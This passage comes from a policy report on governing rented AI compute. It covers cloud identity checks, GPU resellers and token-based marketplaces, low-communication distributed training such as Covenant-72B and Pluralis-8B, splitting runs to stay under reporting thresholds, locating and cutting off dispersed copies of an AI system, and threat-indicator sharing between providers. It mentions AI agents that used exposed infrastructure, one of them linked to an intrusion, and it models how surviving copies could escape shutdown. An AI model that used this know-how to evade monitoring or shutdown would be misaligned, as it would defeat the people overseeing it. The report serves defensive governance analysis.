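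India's 2022 directions already require cloud providers to keep records of each customer's purpose and ownership, as well as validated names and addresses. If that information is true, Indian investigators can compare more than a card and an email address across accounts.

### Objections to identity checks

The industry complains mainly about cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022. They reply that their scheme would affect only a handful of customers, who usually negotiate with a salesperson before getting thousands of accelerators anyway. This is a good defense of their proposal, but it works less well for the Commerce Department's, which would require identity checks even on foreign customers who train no AI.

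The i2Coalition, an industry group, asked the department in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models when deciding what to report. That would save work and avoid inspecting customers' data. A dishonest customer would sign a false certification, though this would at least give the provider clear grounds to close the account.

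Egan and Heim respond to privacy concerns by arguing that billing data is enough, but this doesn't address the risks of holding identity documents. Thieves could steal the documents from the provider, and a dissident could be endangered if a government demanded them. A separate verification company could check the documents and send the provider only the result, but that company would then have to protect them.

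Forgery is the hardest objection to answer. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports that a Cambodian scam network used OpenAI's models to make images of forged documents, including passports. The network was deceiving victims, so this doesn't show that the images would pass a provider's checks. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026) describes a criminal who automated identity verification as part of mass account creation. Fingerprint sells fraud detection, and its article gives no success rate. The case was also a real operation, not a controlled test of AI agents.

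Checking company details against official registers makes a forged image less useful, but shell companies can be genuinely registered. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to report their beneficial owners would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

Even identity checks that criminals can beat make each account more expensive. If a false identity cost $5, PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts would have cost $650,000, probably enough to ruin a business built on free trials. Ten accounts would cost $50, little more than an hour's rent on the GPU machine in Sysdig's case. Identity checks are therefore much better at stopping mass sign-ups than at stopping an operator, human or AI, who needs only a few accounts with powerful machines.

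## Resellers, marketplaces and decentralised compute networks

A cloud company can check the identity of every customer and still not know who is running a particular job, because some customers rent their machines out to others. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a 2026 report on the rental market, mentions renters who split up their clusters and sublet the pieces.

Several companies can be between the hardware and the person using it. Suppose a landlord provides a building, power and cooling to a GPU cloud, which installs its servers there and rents some of them to a reseller. One of the reseller's customers is a platform that runs programs for developers. A developer uses the platform to publish an application, and the end user is whoever uses that application. OpenAI's agents were end users in this sense when they ran code through the application that Modal's customer had left open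 in July 2026.

| Layer | What it knows about the end user | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Nothing | Power draw | Power to a rack or a room |
| GPU cloud | Usually nothing, only who the reseller is | Servers in use, power, traffic | Any server, or the reseller's account |
| Reseller | Usually nothing, only who the platform is | Orders and bills, and the machines if it manages them | The platform's servers |
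| Platform | Usually nothing, only who the developer is | Each container's running time and traffic | One container, or the developer's account |
| Developer | A login or access key, if the application requires one | The application's logs | One user's access, or the application |
| End user | Its own identity | What the application returns | Its own requests |

The companies with the most physical control over the machines usually know the least about who is using them.

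viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026), a report from a commercial directory, counted 588 companies and networks offering GPUs in July 2026. It classed 375 as running their own infrastructure, 76 as resellers and 32 as marketplaces, and had not yet classified the other 105. These are counts of sellers, not chips, so they don't show how much computing people rent through intermediaries.

Only 157 of the 375 sellers with their own infrastructure also ran their own network. The other 218 apparently used internet addresses that belong to another company. A victim who looks up such an address will reach that company before the seller, even if nobody has resold the machine.

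### Resale by contract

Some providers forbid resale. Rescale, which runs a computing platform for engineers, doesn't let customers give outsiders access without its written permission. Others allow it and hold the reseller responsible for its customers. Google Cloud applies its acceptable use rules to resellers, who must not let their end users break them. The supplier terms at SF Compute, a marketplace for GPU clusters, hold a customer responsible for violations by its own users and by anyone who breaks into its account. Cloudflare's *Service-Specific Terms* make customers who run programs on its network solely responsible for what their end users do.

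These clauses establish who is responsible, which helps a provider justify suspending a reseller. They are less useful for identifying the end user, because a reseller can accept full responsibility without recording which customer used which machine. To identify end users quickly, a provider would have to require those records in the contract and set a deadline for handing them over.

Anonymity during a sale matters less if it ends before the workload runs. NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* describe a service that introduces buyers to GPU clouds. The buyer and the cloud learn each other's names only once the cloud accepts a reservation request, and they then sign their own contract. The cloud therefore knows who its direct customer is, but not whether that customer will sublet the machines.

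#### Restricted chips through intermediaries

American export controls stop companies from shipping many advanced chips to China, but Heim and Egan pointed out in December 2023 that the controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips through the cloud. In August 2024 Reuters reported on Chinese tender documents showing that Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an AWS account with access to NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips. The university bought the account through Yunda Technology, a Chinese intermediary.

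AWS may have seen only an ordinary technology company with a modest bill. But the tender documents are weak evidence that AWS was unaware of the university, because they record only what the university bought. They are better evidence about thresholds for identity checks. Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and estimated that renting this much computing would cost at least $350 million, so a $28,000 account falls far below the threshold.

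Another deal was larger and involved more companies, but its customer was easier to identify. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. NVIDIA had sold the chips to a server maker, which sold the servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat ran the machines and knew who its customer was, so an investigator could have got the name from Indosat.

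### Marketplaces for strangers' GPUs

Vast.ai lets people rent out GPUs to strangers. A host installs the company's software, sets a price and lists its machines. A client picks a machine and gets a container on it. *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, the company's page for hosts, is aimed at everyone from professional data centres to people with one to four servers at home, and claims more than 120,000 users. In *Vast.ai's 2025 Year in Review* (2025), the company says it had more than 1,000 machines with the RTX 5090, a powerful gaming card.

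Vast.ai requires hosts to verify their identity. For data centres in its more secure tier, it also records who owns the business and where the business's money comes from, according to *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*. But an investigator is usually looking for the client, not the host. *Vast.ai*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that clients can pay by card or through the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Crypto.com. Those payments may help identify the client, since card issuers and large exchanges check their customers' identities.

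The reviewers rented a machine in Czechia. Vast.ai gave the country but not the host's name, and a lookup of the machine's IP address suggested two possible companies. A victim of an attack would have to start with the same lookup. If the host were a household, the address would probably belong to its internet provider, which would know the household but not the client renting the household's computer.

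A host can often see more of the workload than a large cloud provider can. Containers share the host's operating system, so whoever administers the machine can generally read the containers' files and memory unless the hardware prevents it. Vast.ai says in its *Security FAQ* that containers isolate clients from one another but that protection from hosts "varies significantly", and it advises clients to encrypt sensitive data. It also argues that hosts have little incentive to snoop, because they would risk a reputation that takes time to build.

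Runpod, a similar company, prohibits hosts from inspecting customers' data or analysing their usage patterns, and removes any host that does. This protects customers from hosts they don't know, but it also appears to rule out a host using telemetry to look for hidden training, so Runpod would have to do that monitoring itself.

Runpod is now moving away from small hosts. Its *Community Cloud host program* is closed to new members, but existing hosts can continue if they pass identity checks. Customers still don't learn which company's hardware they will get. SemiAnalysis reports that they can choose only a region and either the "secure" or "community" tier.

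Runpod's terms describe it as "only the venue" that connects hosts with customers, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service. This may limit Runpod's legal liability, but its system still places the containers, so it should be able to stop one. The terms also bar a suspended user from returning under a fake or borrowed name. To enforce that, Runpod has to link the new account to the suspended one.

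### Networks that match jobs to hosts with a token

Akash Network replaces the company between buyers and sellers with a *blockchain*, a public record that many computers maintain together. Anyone can buy or sell computing on Akash without account approval, according to Plisio's *Akash Network Explained*. DEXTools' *What Is Akash Network?* describes how a job is matched with a host.

1. The customer posts a list of what the job needs, such as one H100 GPU, four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory.
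2. The list goes on the blockchain as an order, where every host can see it.
3. Hosts with enough capacity submit sealed bids in AKT, the network's token.
4. The customer accepts a bid, and the blockchain records a lease between the two.

The lease record is public and the customer can't delete it, so an investigator who knows the host can look up the lease long after an ordinary cloud provider's 90-day log would have expired. But the lease identifies the customer only by a *wallet*, an account number that anyone can create for free. To get a name, the investigator would have to trace the wallet's money to an exchange that had checked the wallet owner's identity.

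#### How large the networks are

Akash is a small network. It had 61 active hosts and 217 available GPUs in about May 2026, according to its statistics page, as cited by AMBCrypto. Akash Network reports more than 1,000 GPUs deployed for 2025, though the two figures may not count the same thing. By comparison, a single SoftBank system has more than 4,000 NVIDIA B200 chips, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) puts total customer spending on Akash since it began at $5 million, which is a tenth of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

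TokenPost reports figures from Messari, a cryptocurrency research firm, that also give a rough idea of how long jobs last. In the first quarter of 2026, customers opened 43,540 leases, and an average of 583 were active at a time. If the number of active leases is fairly steady, their average length is the number active divided by the number opened per day:

583 ÷ (43,540 ÷ 90) ≈ 1.2 days, or about 29 hours.

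Many leases probably end much sooner than this average, because a few that run for months would raise it. Revenue for the quarter was $253,250, or about 20 cents per hour for each active lease. That is too little to rent a data-centre GPU, so most jobs probably didn't use one.

Claims about the size of io.net, another token network, differ far more. *AI Compute Demand Is Outpacing Supply, And Crypto Networks Are Stepping In* cites the company's claim of more than 100,000 GPU devices. Own Your Mind, an anonymous site that rates such projects, reports 327,000 registered devices but only about 6,720, or 2%, verified as active each day. It says the figures were inflated after a 2024 attack in which people registered fake machines. The site is a weak source, but the gap is a good reason not to treat registered devices as usable computing power.

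#### Whether anyone can switch them off

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that AI models might run on a network with no central coordinator, leaving no obvious point at which to intervene. A publicly available model is easier to stop today because running it at scale takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large data centres. Kryś et al. report that developers of decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

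Today's networks only partly fit that description. Own Your Mind says io.net's matching system is centralised and its software is closed. If so, the company could probably stop a job itself, much as Runpod could. On Akash, a host can end a lease on its own machine, but the customer can post the job again and another host can accept it. Blocking the customer's wallet achieves little because the customer can create another for free.

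An authority could in principle contact all 61 active hosts, but it would have to identify them, and they would have to be willing to help. This would become harder if many households joined. According to Javed, Akash launched in early 2026 a test version of a service for owners of consumer GPUs.

### One request sent to different layers

Suppose a GPU cloud rents 64 servers to a reseller with 40 customers. One customer is a platform that uses ten of the servers to run containers for 300 developers, with one container per developer and 30 per server. One developer's application has 2,000 users, and one of them is using it to attack a hospital. The hospital knows the address the attack came from and the time, and asks someone to stop the job.

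| Who gets the request | What it can find | The least it can cut off | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Which room the GPU cloud rents | Power to the room | All of the cloud's customers in that room |
| GPU cloud, if each server has its own address | The server | One server | 29 other developers and their users |
| GPU cloud, if the reseller's customers share an address | The reseller | 64 servers | The reseller's 39 other customers, and everyone else on the platform |
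| Platform | The container | One container | The application's 1,999 other users |
| Developer | The user, if the application requires a login | One user's access | Nobody |

The landlord can act without anyone's help, but doing so would shut down far more than the attack and erase the memory of every machine in the room. The developer can stop the attack without affecting anyone else, but may be an amateur who doesn't read email at weekends, or may be the attacker. The platform is often the best compromise, since it can find the container in its own records and is likely to have staff on call.

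The hospital probably can't contact the platform directly, because a public address lookup gives only the name of the GPU cloud or its network company. The request then has to go from the cloud to the reseller to the platform. If each of the three companies took four hours to handle it, the container would keep running for 12 hours.

### Waiting for the reseller, or cutting off everyone

If the GPU cloud knows only the reseller, it can wait for the reseller to respond while the attack continues, or suspend every customer behind the reseller. Suspending them all can take many innocent customers offline, as Google Cloud's mistaken suspension of Railway showed. Some companies reserve the right to suspend accounts before investigating. Laravel Vapor, a platform for running web applications, says that when it detects inappropriate activity, it will deactivate all of a customer's accounts, possibly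 without notice, until it has investigated.

The choice depends partly on how long the reseller will take. Suppose the attack causes *h* dollars of harm an hour and the reseller takes *t* hours to identify the culprit. A full suspension stops the harm at once, but each of *n* innocent customers loses *c* dollars an hour until the reseller answers, plus a fixed cost *f* to restart. Suspending everyone does less damage than waiting if *h* is greater than *nc* and

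*t* > *nf* ÷ (*h* − *nc*).

Suppose a suspension would cost each of the reseller's 39 other customers $200 an hour, plus $1,000 to restart. If the attack costs $125,000 an hour, about the rate in the Jet Night case, the cloud provider should suspend everyone when it expects to wait more than 20 minutes. At $10,000 an hour, that threshold rises to nearly 18 hours. Below $7,800 an hour, suspending everyone always costs more than the attack.

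The cloud provider would have to guess most of these numbers, and there is no obvious way to quantify the harm from an attack on a hospital or from a suspension that takes one offline. The formula also assumes that the reseller is honest. A reseller working with the attacker may never answer, and asking it would warn the attacker.

The cloud provider can also take milder steps. It can block traffic from the reseller's servers to the victim, which leaves most other customers unaffected but doesn't protect the next victim. It can stop the reseller from starting new machines, which leaves the attacker fewer machines to move to. TensorDock, a GPU marketplace, reserves the right to slow the connection of a client that uses far more bandwidth than others. A cloud provider could slow a reseller's traffic in the same way, though this might barely affect an agent sending short commands.

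### Low prices, privacy and the gap in oversight

Sellers argue that intermediaries make computing cheaper by using idle machines. Akash Network claimed in 2025 that running models on its network cost 70–85% less than on an AWS service. Customers also have good reasons to want privacy, especially from a stranger who owns the machine. Kryś and colleagues say that decentralised AI could keep a few companies from gaining too much power, and could let people train models on private data without handing it over. They take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall.

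Regulators are more concerned about not knowing who the user is. Heim and Egan favour controls on rented computing because a chip seller can't control who uses the chip afterwards, whereas a cloud provider can keep checking its customers and cut them off. Resale weakens this argument because the provider can still cut off access but no longer knows who is using the service.

A rule could require each reseller to check its own customers. Heim and Egan report that President Biden asked for this requirement for foreign resellers of American cloud services in his 2023 order on AI, which has since been revoked. The Commerce Department's proposed rule includes the requirement, but the rule was not yet final in March 2025. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to stop operators from splitting training runs among providers.

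Even a finished rule would be hard to apply to Akash, where no company opens the customer's account. A government could require hosts to identify customers, but a household renting out a gaming computer is poorly equipped to do so. Heim and Egan also warn that if the United States acts alone, customers may move to less regulated countries, and American providers may transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners the rules don't cover.

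## Finding one system spread over many sites

A reseller can hide who is renting a group of machines, but those machines are often in one data centre, where somebody can disconnect them all. An operator can also spread one AI system over several sites and providers, so that each provider sees and controls only part of it. This is harder during training, because machines that train a model together have to exchange data, while copies of a finished model can run independently.

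### Why ordinary training is easy to locate

Accelerators training a large model in the usual way share their corrections to the weights after every step, and none can start the next until all have finished. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs. Data moves between servers in such a cluster at tens of gigabytes a second, hundreds of times faster than over a typical internet connection.

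Developers therefore put the machines close together, which makes the site easy to detect. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that nobody can hide a site of this size from satellites and power grid monitoring. A cloud provider can detect such a run without satellites because the customer has to ask it for thousands of accelerators on a fast network.

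Lockstep also makes the job easy to interrupt, since one failed machine stalls all the others. Training of Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Developers prepare for this by saving the model often and keeping spare machines, so a provider that cuts off one machine may pause the job only briefly. However, the provider can find the other machines by following the traffic inside its own data centre.

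Some companies already train across several data centres, partly because a single site can't always get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. They call this *distributed* training, in which one organisation coordinates machines in different places. In *decentralised* training, members of the public contribute machines and no central organisation coordinates them. Unlike a distributed run, a fully decentralised run would have no owner who could stop it, but no training system was fully decentralised when they wrote.

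### Training with little communication

Both kinds of training become easier if the machines communicate less often. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. Each participant, or worker, was a group of at least eight GPUs.

1. Every worker starts a round with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data for a number of *local steps*, without contacting the others. Covenant-72B used 30.
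3. The worker subtracts its new weights from those it started with.
4. It compresses the differences. Covenant's workers sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 and rounded each to two bits. They saved what they had left out and added most of it to the next round's differences.
5. The workers exchange their compressed differences and subtract the average from the starting weights. They now have identical models again and begin another round.

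If two workers start with a weight of 10, and after 30 steps one has reached 8 and the other 9, their weights have fallen by 2 and 1. The average drop is 1.5, so both continue from 8.5.

Averaging can also make a model worse. Rahman compares training to walking downhill. If two workers descend parallel valleys, the average of their positions may be on the hill between them. The more workers there are, and the longer they train separately, the more computing they waste.

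#### How far the traffic falls

The average rate at which a worker uploads data is

*r* = *Nb* ÷ (*cHt*),

where *N* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of bits per weight before compression, *c* is the compression factor, *H* is the number of local steps and *t* is the length of a step in seconds. In Covenant-72B, 30 steps took 20 minutes, so *t* was 40. The compression factor was about 146, measured against 32-bit numbers.

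| How the workers synchronise | Size of one update | Average upload per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 288 gigabytes | 57.6 gigabits per second |
| Every 30 steps, uncompressed | 288 gigabytes | 1.9 gigabits per second |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 2 gigabytes | 13 megabits per second |

The average upload rate falls by a factor of 4,380 (30 × 146), to about that of one high-quality video stream. The formula leaves out the pause for communication, which averaged 70 seconds a round.

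Downloads were much larger because each worker needed every other worker's updates. With 20 workers, each would download 19 updates, or about 37 gigabytes, in every round of roughly 21 minutes, which adds up to about 2.5 terabytes a day. A provider could notice machines whose accelerators are always busy and whose downloads come in large, regular bursts, though some honest customers' machines would probably fit that description too.

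Each worker uploaded its updates to storage at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and downloaded the others' updates from there, so a provider looking for connections between the workers would have found none. Its flow records would show traffic only to and from Cloudflare, which also serves a great many ordinary websites.

All participants could see where the others kept their updates in the shared storage. An investigator who joined the run could therefore also have listed the storage accounts and asked Cloudflare who held them.

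### Runs completed over the internet

Google researchers introduced the basic method, DiLoCo, in 2023. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that DiLoCo and a 2024 follow-up trained models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, using about 500 times less communication than usual.

INTELLECT-1 applied the method later in 2024 to a model with 10 billion weights, using GPUs on different continents. Psyche Consilience, listed under 2025, has 40 billion weights, but Lidin and colleagues found that the version from its first run scored 24.2% on MMLU, a four-choice test on which random guessing would score about 25%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster and released in 2023. The comparison is loose because the two models' training data differed.

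| Run | Weights | Machines at one time | Training operations | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 8 GPUs each | About 6 × 10²² | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 contributing groups of at least 8 GPUs | 4.8 × 10²³ | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | About 60 from the public and 44 of the company's own | 3.1 × 10²² | 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as an ordinary cluster |

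The INTELLECT-1 total is calculated from the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The efficiency figures are not comparable with one another because the first two count only time lost to communication, not any loss from averaging models that have drifted apart.

The number of machines or groups can exceed the number of sites, since one participant may have several in the same building. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole Covenant run, but they used blockchain identifiers, which can change hands and don't show where the GPUs were.

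In May 2026, Rahman described Covenant-72B as the largest published training run based on DiLoCo. He cites an estimate that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 140 times as many as Covenant-72B used and over 2,000 times as many as Pluralis-8B used. The largest models of 2026 probably used more than GPT-5.

#### Dividing the model itself

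Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis divided their model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages and gave each machine only one, whereas Covenant's workers each held the whole model. Data passed through a machine in every stage and back again. Machines in the same stage trained separately and averaged a random 5% of their weights every 20 steps.

This allowed much smaller machines to take part. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 machines from outside the company contributed, and 55% of them had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming card. An investigator who copied the memory of one of these machines would have recovered only four of the model's 32 layers.

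The design needs steadier communication than Covenant's because data is always moving between stages. Without compression, each small batch would have required sending 671 megabits across every boundary between stages. Pluralis compressed this 100-fold but still required contributors to have download speeds of at least 200 megabits per second. Since the traffic is nearly constant, a provider that found one machine might be able to find others from its flow records.

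### Splitting a run between providers

*Compute structuring* means dividing or disguising a workload to stay below a legal threshold for training operations, much as bank customers split payments to avoid reports. An operator can run the pieces one after another, with each provider continuing from the weights the last one produced, or run them at the same time and synchronise them. Low-communication training makes the second method much more practical.

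Suppose providers must report any training above 10²⁶ operations, and a company runs four jobs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, each at a different provider. Together the jobs use 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, but none reaches the threshold alone, so no provider has anything to report even if its records are complete and correct. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies this as the main limitation of provider records, which cover only the work done on that provider's own systems.

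Seferis and Fist propose a two-stage method for detecting structuring. They argue that regulators could probably use it with information that providers mostly collect already, according to Heim and colleagues.

1. Each provider checks a job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as potential training. The limit on operations is well below the legal threshold, for example 10²⁴ instead of 10²⁶, so that the pieces of a split run still show up.
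2. Providers report these jobs to one another or to a regulator. For each customer, the regulator adds up jobs that ran in sequence, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total is too large or the combined speed too high, it inspects the customer.

They argue that a disguise can only add activity to a job. An operator can make training look busier or more irregular, but the job still needs the same number of operations. They accept many false alarms because they expect that only a few companies can afford such large runs.

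The total is correct only if the regulator knows that all the jobs belong to the same customer. If the company in the example had rented each cluster through a different shell company, the regulator would see four customers, each below the threshold. It would first have to link them, using the same kinds of evidence that link accounts at a single provider.

Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training. This is more plausible for hosting a whole run than for hosting part of one. If a run can use many small clusters, the regulator needs reports from many more of the hundreds of companies that rent out GPUs.

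They acknowledge that their method would fail against simultaneous jobs that exchange almost no data. But they think traffic at frontier scale would still be detectable after a thousandfold reduction, and that the exchanges would come at regular intervals. The experiments they cite used models of at most a billion weights. Covenant-72B has since cut traffic by a factor of more than 4,000 on a much larger model, although its downloads were still substantial. Kryś and colleagues add that operators could probably disguise the timing of the exchanges.

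Seferis and Fist also say that a training job should not normally exchange data with the outside world, so one that does is suspicious. But honest customers may stream training data from elsewhere or save copies of the model with another company, so the provider would need to check this signal against the customer's explanation.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* raises the more basic objection that the scheme depends on each provider correctly classifying the jobs on its own GPUs, and fails if customers can disguise training. The study's tests were too small to settle whether customers can do this for large runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers become less accurate when an operator spreads training over several providers.

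### What isolating some of the machines does

A provider that finds part of a training run spread over many sites can cut off only the machines it hosts. If every worker has a complete copy of the model, the remaining workers keep training. Suppose 20 equal workers have 30 days of training left and a provider isolates five. The other 15 together train at 75% of the original speed, so they finish in 40 days.

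The delay would be even shorter if other workers replaced the lost ones. On average, 24.4 groups submitted updates to Covenant-72B in each round and it used updates from only 16.9, so it had substitutes ready. Pluralis admitted about 60 outside machines at a time. Over the whole run, 612 internet addresses asked to join and 404 never got in, so isolating ten machines would mostly have made room for others.

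The Pluralis run underwent something like a partial isolation about two-thirds of the way through, when a large group of machines left at once. Avraham and colleagues do not establish why, but suggest that an owner may have withdrawn them or a provider may have had an outage. The model's error rose briefly, then returned to its previous course within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening, which took at least a day or two at the run's average pace of 1,500 steps a day. In total, machines left the run 607 times.

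Cutting a connection cleanly may disrupt training less than slowing it. In tests with a smaller model, Pluralis found that training suffered only when participation in averaging fell below about 85%, and recovered fully once the system removed the failing machines. A slow machine that stays in the run can keep spoiling the averages until the system expels it. Pluralis expelled any machine that failed twice within three rounds.

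The effect also depends on which machines the provider isolates. Each of Pluralis's five middle stages typically had about 15 machines. Isolating three in each stage might barely have slowed the run, because Pluralis had given these stages spare capacity. Isolating all 15 in one stage would have stopped training, because all data has to pass through every stage. To do this, a provider would have to know which machines held that stage, and the run's admission service would send new arrivals there to replace them.

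Pluralis could have stopped the run. The first and last stages ran only on 24 of its own machines, and every contributor had to join through its admission service, which recorded their account and machines. With a court order for that record, an investigator could have identified the participants much faster than by tracing their traffic. But anyone with the latest saved copy of the model could have resumed training elsewhere. Pluralis saved a copy every 500 steps, so a shutdown would have lost at most about eight hours of work.

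### Finished copies that work alone

At full participation, the training run for Covenant-72B used groups of GPUs totaling at least 160 NVIDIA B200 chips. The finished model's weights take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so they fit in the 192 gigabytes of memory on a single B200. The same 160 chips could therefore run 160 separate copies of the model.

These copies don't need to synchronise, because running a model doesn't change its weights. They may produce no traffic between sites for a provider to follow, and isolating one has no effect on the others. The bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart suggest for blocking large training runs would not stop the copies, because text can still get through.

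To stop the system completely, responders have to find every copy. Suppose it has 30 copies, and responders have a 95% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of finding all 30 is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. On average, responders miss 1.5 copies. Cutting off 29 copies removes almost all of the system's capacity and may end an attack that needs many agents at once, but the last copy still has all the weights. If it could get more machines and double the number of copies each day, there would be 32 after five days.

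The chances of finding each copy are rarely independent. Copies that one operator started may share an access key, a disk image or a payment card, so finding one may help responders find the rest. Agents that work together also need somewhere to leave messages and files, such as the account that helped link OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. Copies that different people downloaded and started don't have these links.

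A very large model may need several machines to run each copy. Those machines have to exchange data for every token, so they are normally close together, and isolating one of them stops that copy. This makes the largest models easier to find and cut off than small ones.

### Whether anyone can govern computing this dispersed

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI is simply one use of distributed computing. He thinks governing AI in general would require control over data, chips, networks and software everywhere, so governments should regulate particular applications instead. Training runs conducted over the internet give his argument some support. Pluralis, for example, has published its software, and people with gaming graphics cards helped train its model.

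Rahman likewise concludes from his modelling that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training while using only sites too small for any proposed monitoring rule to cover. His estimate is uncertain for the largest models because he extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 workers and 16 billion weights.

Kryś and colleagues reply that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power but doesn't reduce how much they need. Large companies can adopt the same methods and would still have far more chips. Rahman also thinks governance can work, if governments track chips instead of looking only for big data centres. Spreading out a run wastes computing power, so the operator needs more chips than it would at a single site, which makes it harder to avoid a register that covers most chips. He also recommends rewards for whistleblowers,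 inspections and ordinary intelligence work, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic. Scher and Thiergart likewise favour tracking chips, because distributed training lets many data centres act as one.

This reply is convincing for frontier models, which still need far more computing power than any training run over the internet has used. It is much weaker for small models and for copies of models that are already trained. Proposals for monitoring AI hardware generally leave out consumer graphics cards, so a register based on those proposals would have missed many of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B.

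## Sharing evidence between providers

When an operator splits one AI system among four providers, each provider holds part of the evidence. One may have the operator's payment card details, another the operator's sign-in IP address, and another a copy of the program. Each provider can link accounts on its own systems, but to find the operator's accounts elsewhere, it has to tell the other providers what to look for.

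### What one provider could tell another

The table ranks the main kinds of indicator by roughly how long they stay useful. An operator who learns of the investigation can shorten most of these times.

| Indicator | How long it stays useful | What it exposes about innocent customers |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a weights file or private disk image | Years, unless someone changes the file | Very little |
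| Payment card or bank account | Months to years | A great deal, especially if a thief is using a stranger's card |
| Behaviour, such as the timing of calls | Weeks to months | Little, though honest customers may behave alike |
| SSH key or server certificate | Weeks to months | Little, unless a contractor uses it for several clients |
| Stolen access key | Hours to weeks, until the victim revokes it | Who the victim is, and a way into the account if the message includes the secret part |
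| IP address | Minutes to weeks | Whoever held the address before or holds it next |

A provider should share an address only with a start and end time, but an address can be useful for longer than its place in the table suggests. In the intrusion that Elastic Security Labs described, the intruder used all eight stolen identities from one address. Cybersecurity360's *Intrusione CyberStrikeAI su AWS* reports that the activity set off 78 alerts, 65 of them on the first day and none of high severity. The intruder returned after two weeks of silence, and analysts could make sense of the alerts only by grouping them by address. Two neighbouring addresses presented the same certificate as the intruder's server, so another provider could have used that certificate to look for related machines.

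Behaviour can link accounts that share no address or key. Read and McCarthy found that test calls made with the two stolen AI keys they followed came about a minute apart, day after day, from the same small program. They concluded that one operator was checking both keys, which neither victim could have seen from its own logs.

### How a message travels

Security teams commonly exchange indicators in STIX, a machine-readable format, and send them using a protocol called TAXII.

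1. An analyst at provider A writes a STIX record with the attacker's address, the time the attack began, the time the record expires and the analyst's confidence in it.
2. The analyst marks how far recipients may pass the record on, from named people only to the general public.
3. A's software sends the record to a TAXII server, often one that a sharing centre runs. The centre may remove A's name.
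4. Provider B's software checks the server regularly and downloads the record.
5. B searches its own logs for the address during the stated hours, and its staff decide what a match justifies.

The record can reach B within minutes, but B's staff may take much longer to act on it. STIX has standard fields for addresses, file hashes, user accounts and certificates but none for payment cards, so providers would have to agree on an extension.

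| Channel | Who takes part | Does it reach cloud abuse desks? | Does it reach GPU clouds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector sharing centres | Security teams at companies in one industry | Only if the security team passes records on | Only those that join |
| Government programmes | Agencies and companies that enrol | Only if the security team passes records on | Only those that enrol |
| Anti-abuse associations, such as M3AAWG | Email, network and hosting companies | Yes, at member companies | Only those that join |
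| Frontier Model Forum | Six large technology and AI companies | Possibly, at Amazon, Google and Microsoft | No specialist GPU cloud is a member |
| Direct contact | Any two companies | Yes | Yes, if somebody answers |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to the models and dangerous capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *Progress Update* says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and may also share indicators and information about attackers.

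The agreement covers attempts to break into or manipulate AI models. An attack on a hospital from a rented machine doesn't clearly fit, even if an AI system is running on that machine. The forum's slides also separate information sharing from incident response, which happens in real time between the affected parties (Frontier Model Forum).

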